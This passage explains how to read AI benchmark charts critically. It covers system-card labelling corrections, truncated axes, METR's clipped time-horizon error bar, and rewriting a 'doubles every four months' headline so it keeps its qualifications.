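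Labelling mistakes are harder to spot because the figure still looks consistent. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable did best on a business simulation, from max to high. It therefore helps to check the changelog before citing a launch document.

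A simplification is not an error if readers can tell what the author left out. The Mythos Preview card plots individual runs of a biology task, eight for each model, but omits runs that scored below the median human. Its caption includes this rule and identifies the one hidden run, from Opus 4.5. Rounding 399.42 to 399 is also harmless because no comparison depends on the missing digits.

### Cut-off axes and clipped error bars

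A bar's length represents its value, so a bar chart normally needs to start at zero. For example, Artificial Analysis scores Fable at 65 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. On an axis that starts at 55, Fable's bar is twice as long as Gemini's, although its score is only 8% higher. Readers judge dots by position, so a dot plot doesn't need to start at zero, and a narrower axis can make real differences easier to see. Dots are also better for an index such as the ECI, whose zero point is arbitrary.

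Cutting off the top of an axis can hide uncertainty. Critics of METR's time-horizon chart complained that it cut off the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. That interval runs from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, so on a log axis the error bar should extend about twice as far above the estimate as below it. If the axis stopped at 24 hours, the bar would look shorter above the estimate than below, and a reader would think the true value was less uncertain on the high side than on the low side.

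Lee found the full interval by hovering over the dot on METR's website, which isn't possible with a screenshot. An arrowhead where the interval was cut off, with the number 66 beside it, would have solved the problem. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

A METR researcher replied to the critics that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share, so the differences between models are generally significant. This is a good reason not to dismiss the ranking just because the error bars overlap. But it doesn't justify hiding part of an error bar, and the researcher agreed that METR probably needs a better way to present the uncertainty.

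### Tracing "doubles every four months" back to the tests

A headline might read "AI's abilities double every four months" when, according to the caption of the chart behind it, what doubles is METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks. Doubling that horizon doesn't mean a model makes half as many mistakes or works twice as fast.

The four-month figure comes from a straight line fitted to recent models up to December 2025. Lee, writing in April 2026, used the slower long-run pace of "every six or seven months" and gave dates for week-long and month-long tasks on the condition that this pace continues. The present-tense "double" leaves out that condition.

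The dots on that line are estimates too. By Lee's rounded figures, the horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 months. Using the ends of the Opus interval instead of its central estimate gives a range of 2.1 to 4.8 months.

The only direct measurements are the models' passes and failures and the human times that METR recorded. An accurate version of the headline needs two sentences:

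METR tested AI models on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and newer models completed more of the long ones. Curves fitted to the results suggest that the length of tasks the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every four months in the period up to December 2025.

The first sentence reports METR's measurements, and the second reports what analysts inferred from them. An editor with room for only one line could write "Length of software tasks AI can do half the time has doubled about every four months, analysis suggests", which keeps the most important qualifications.
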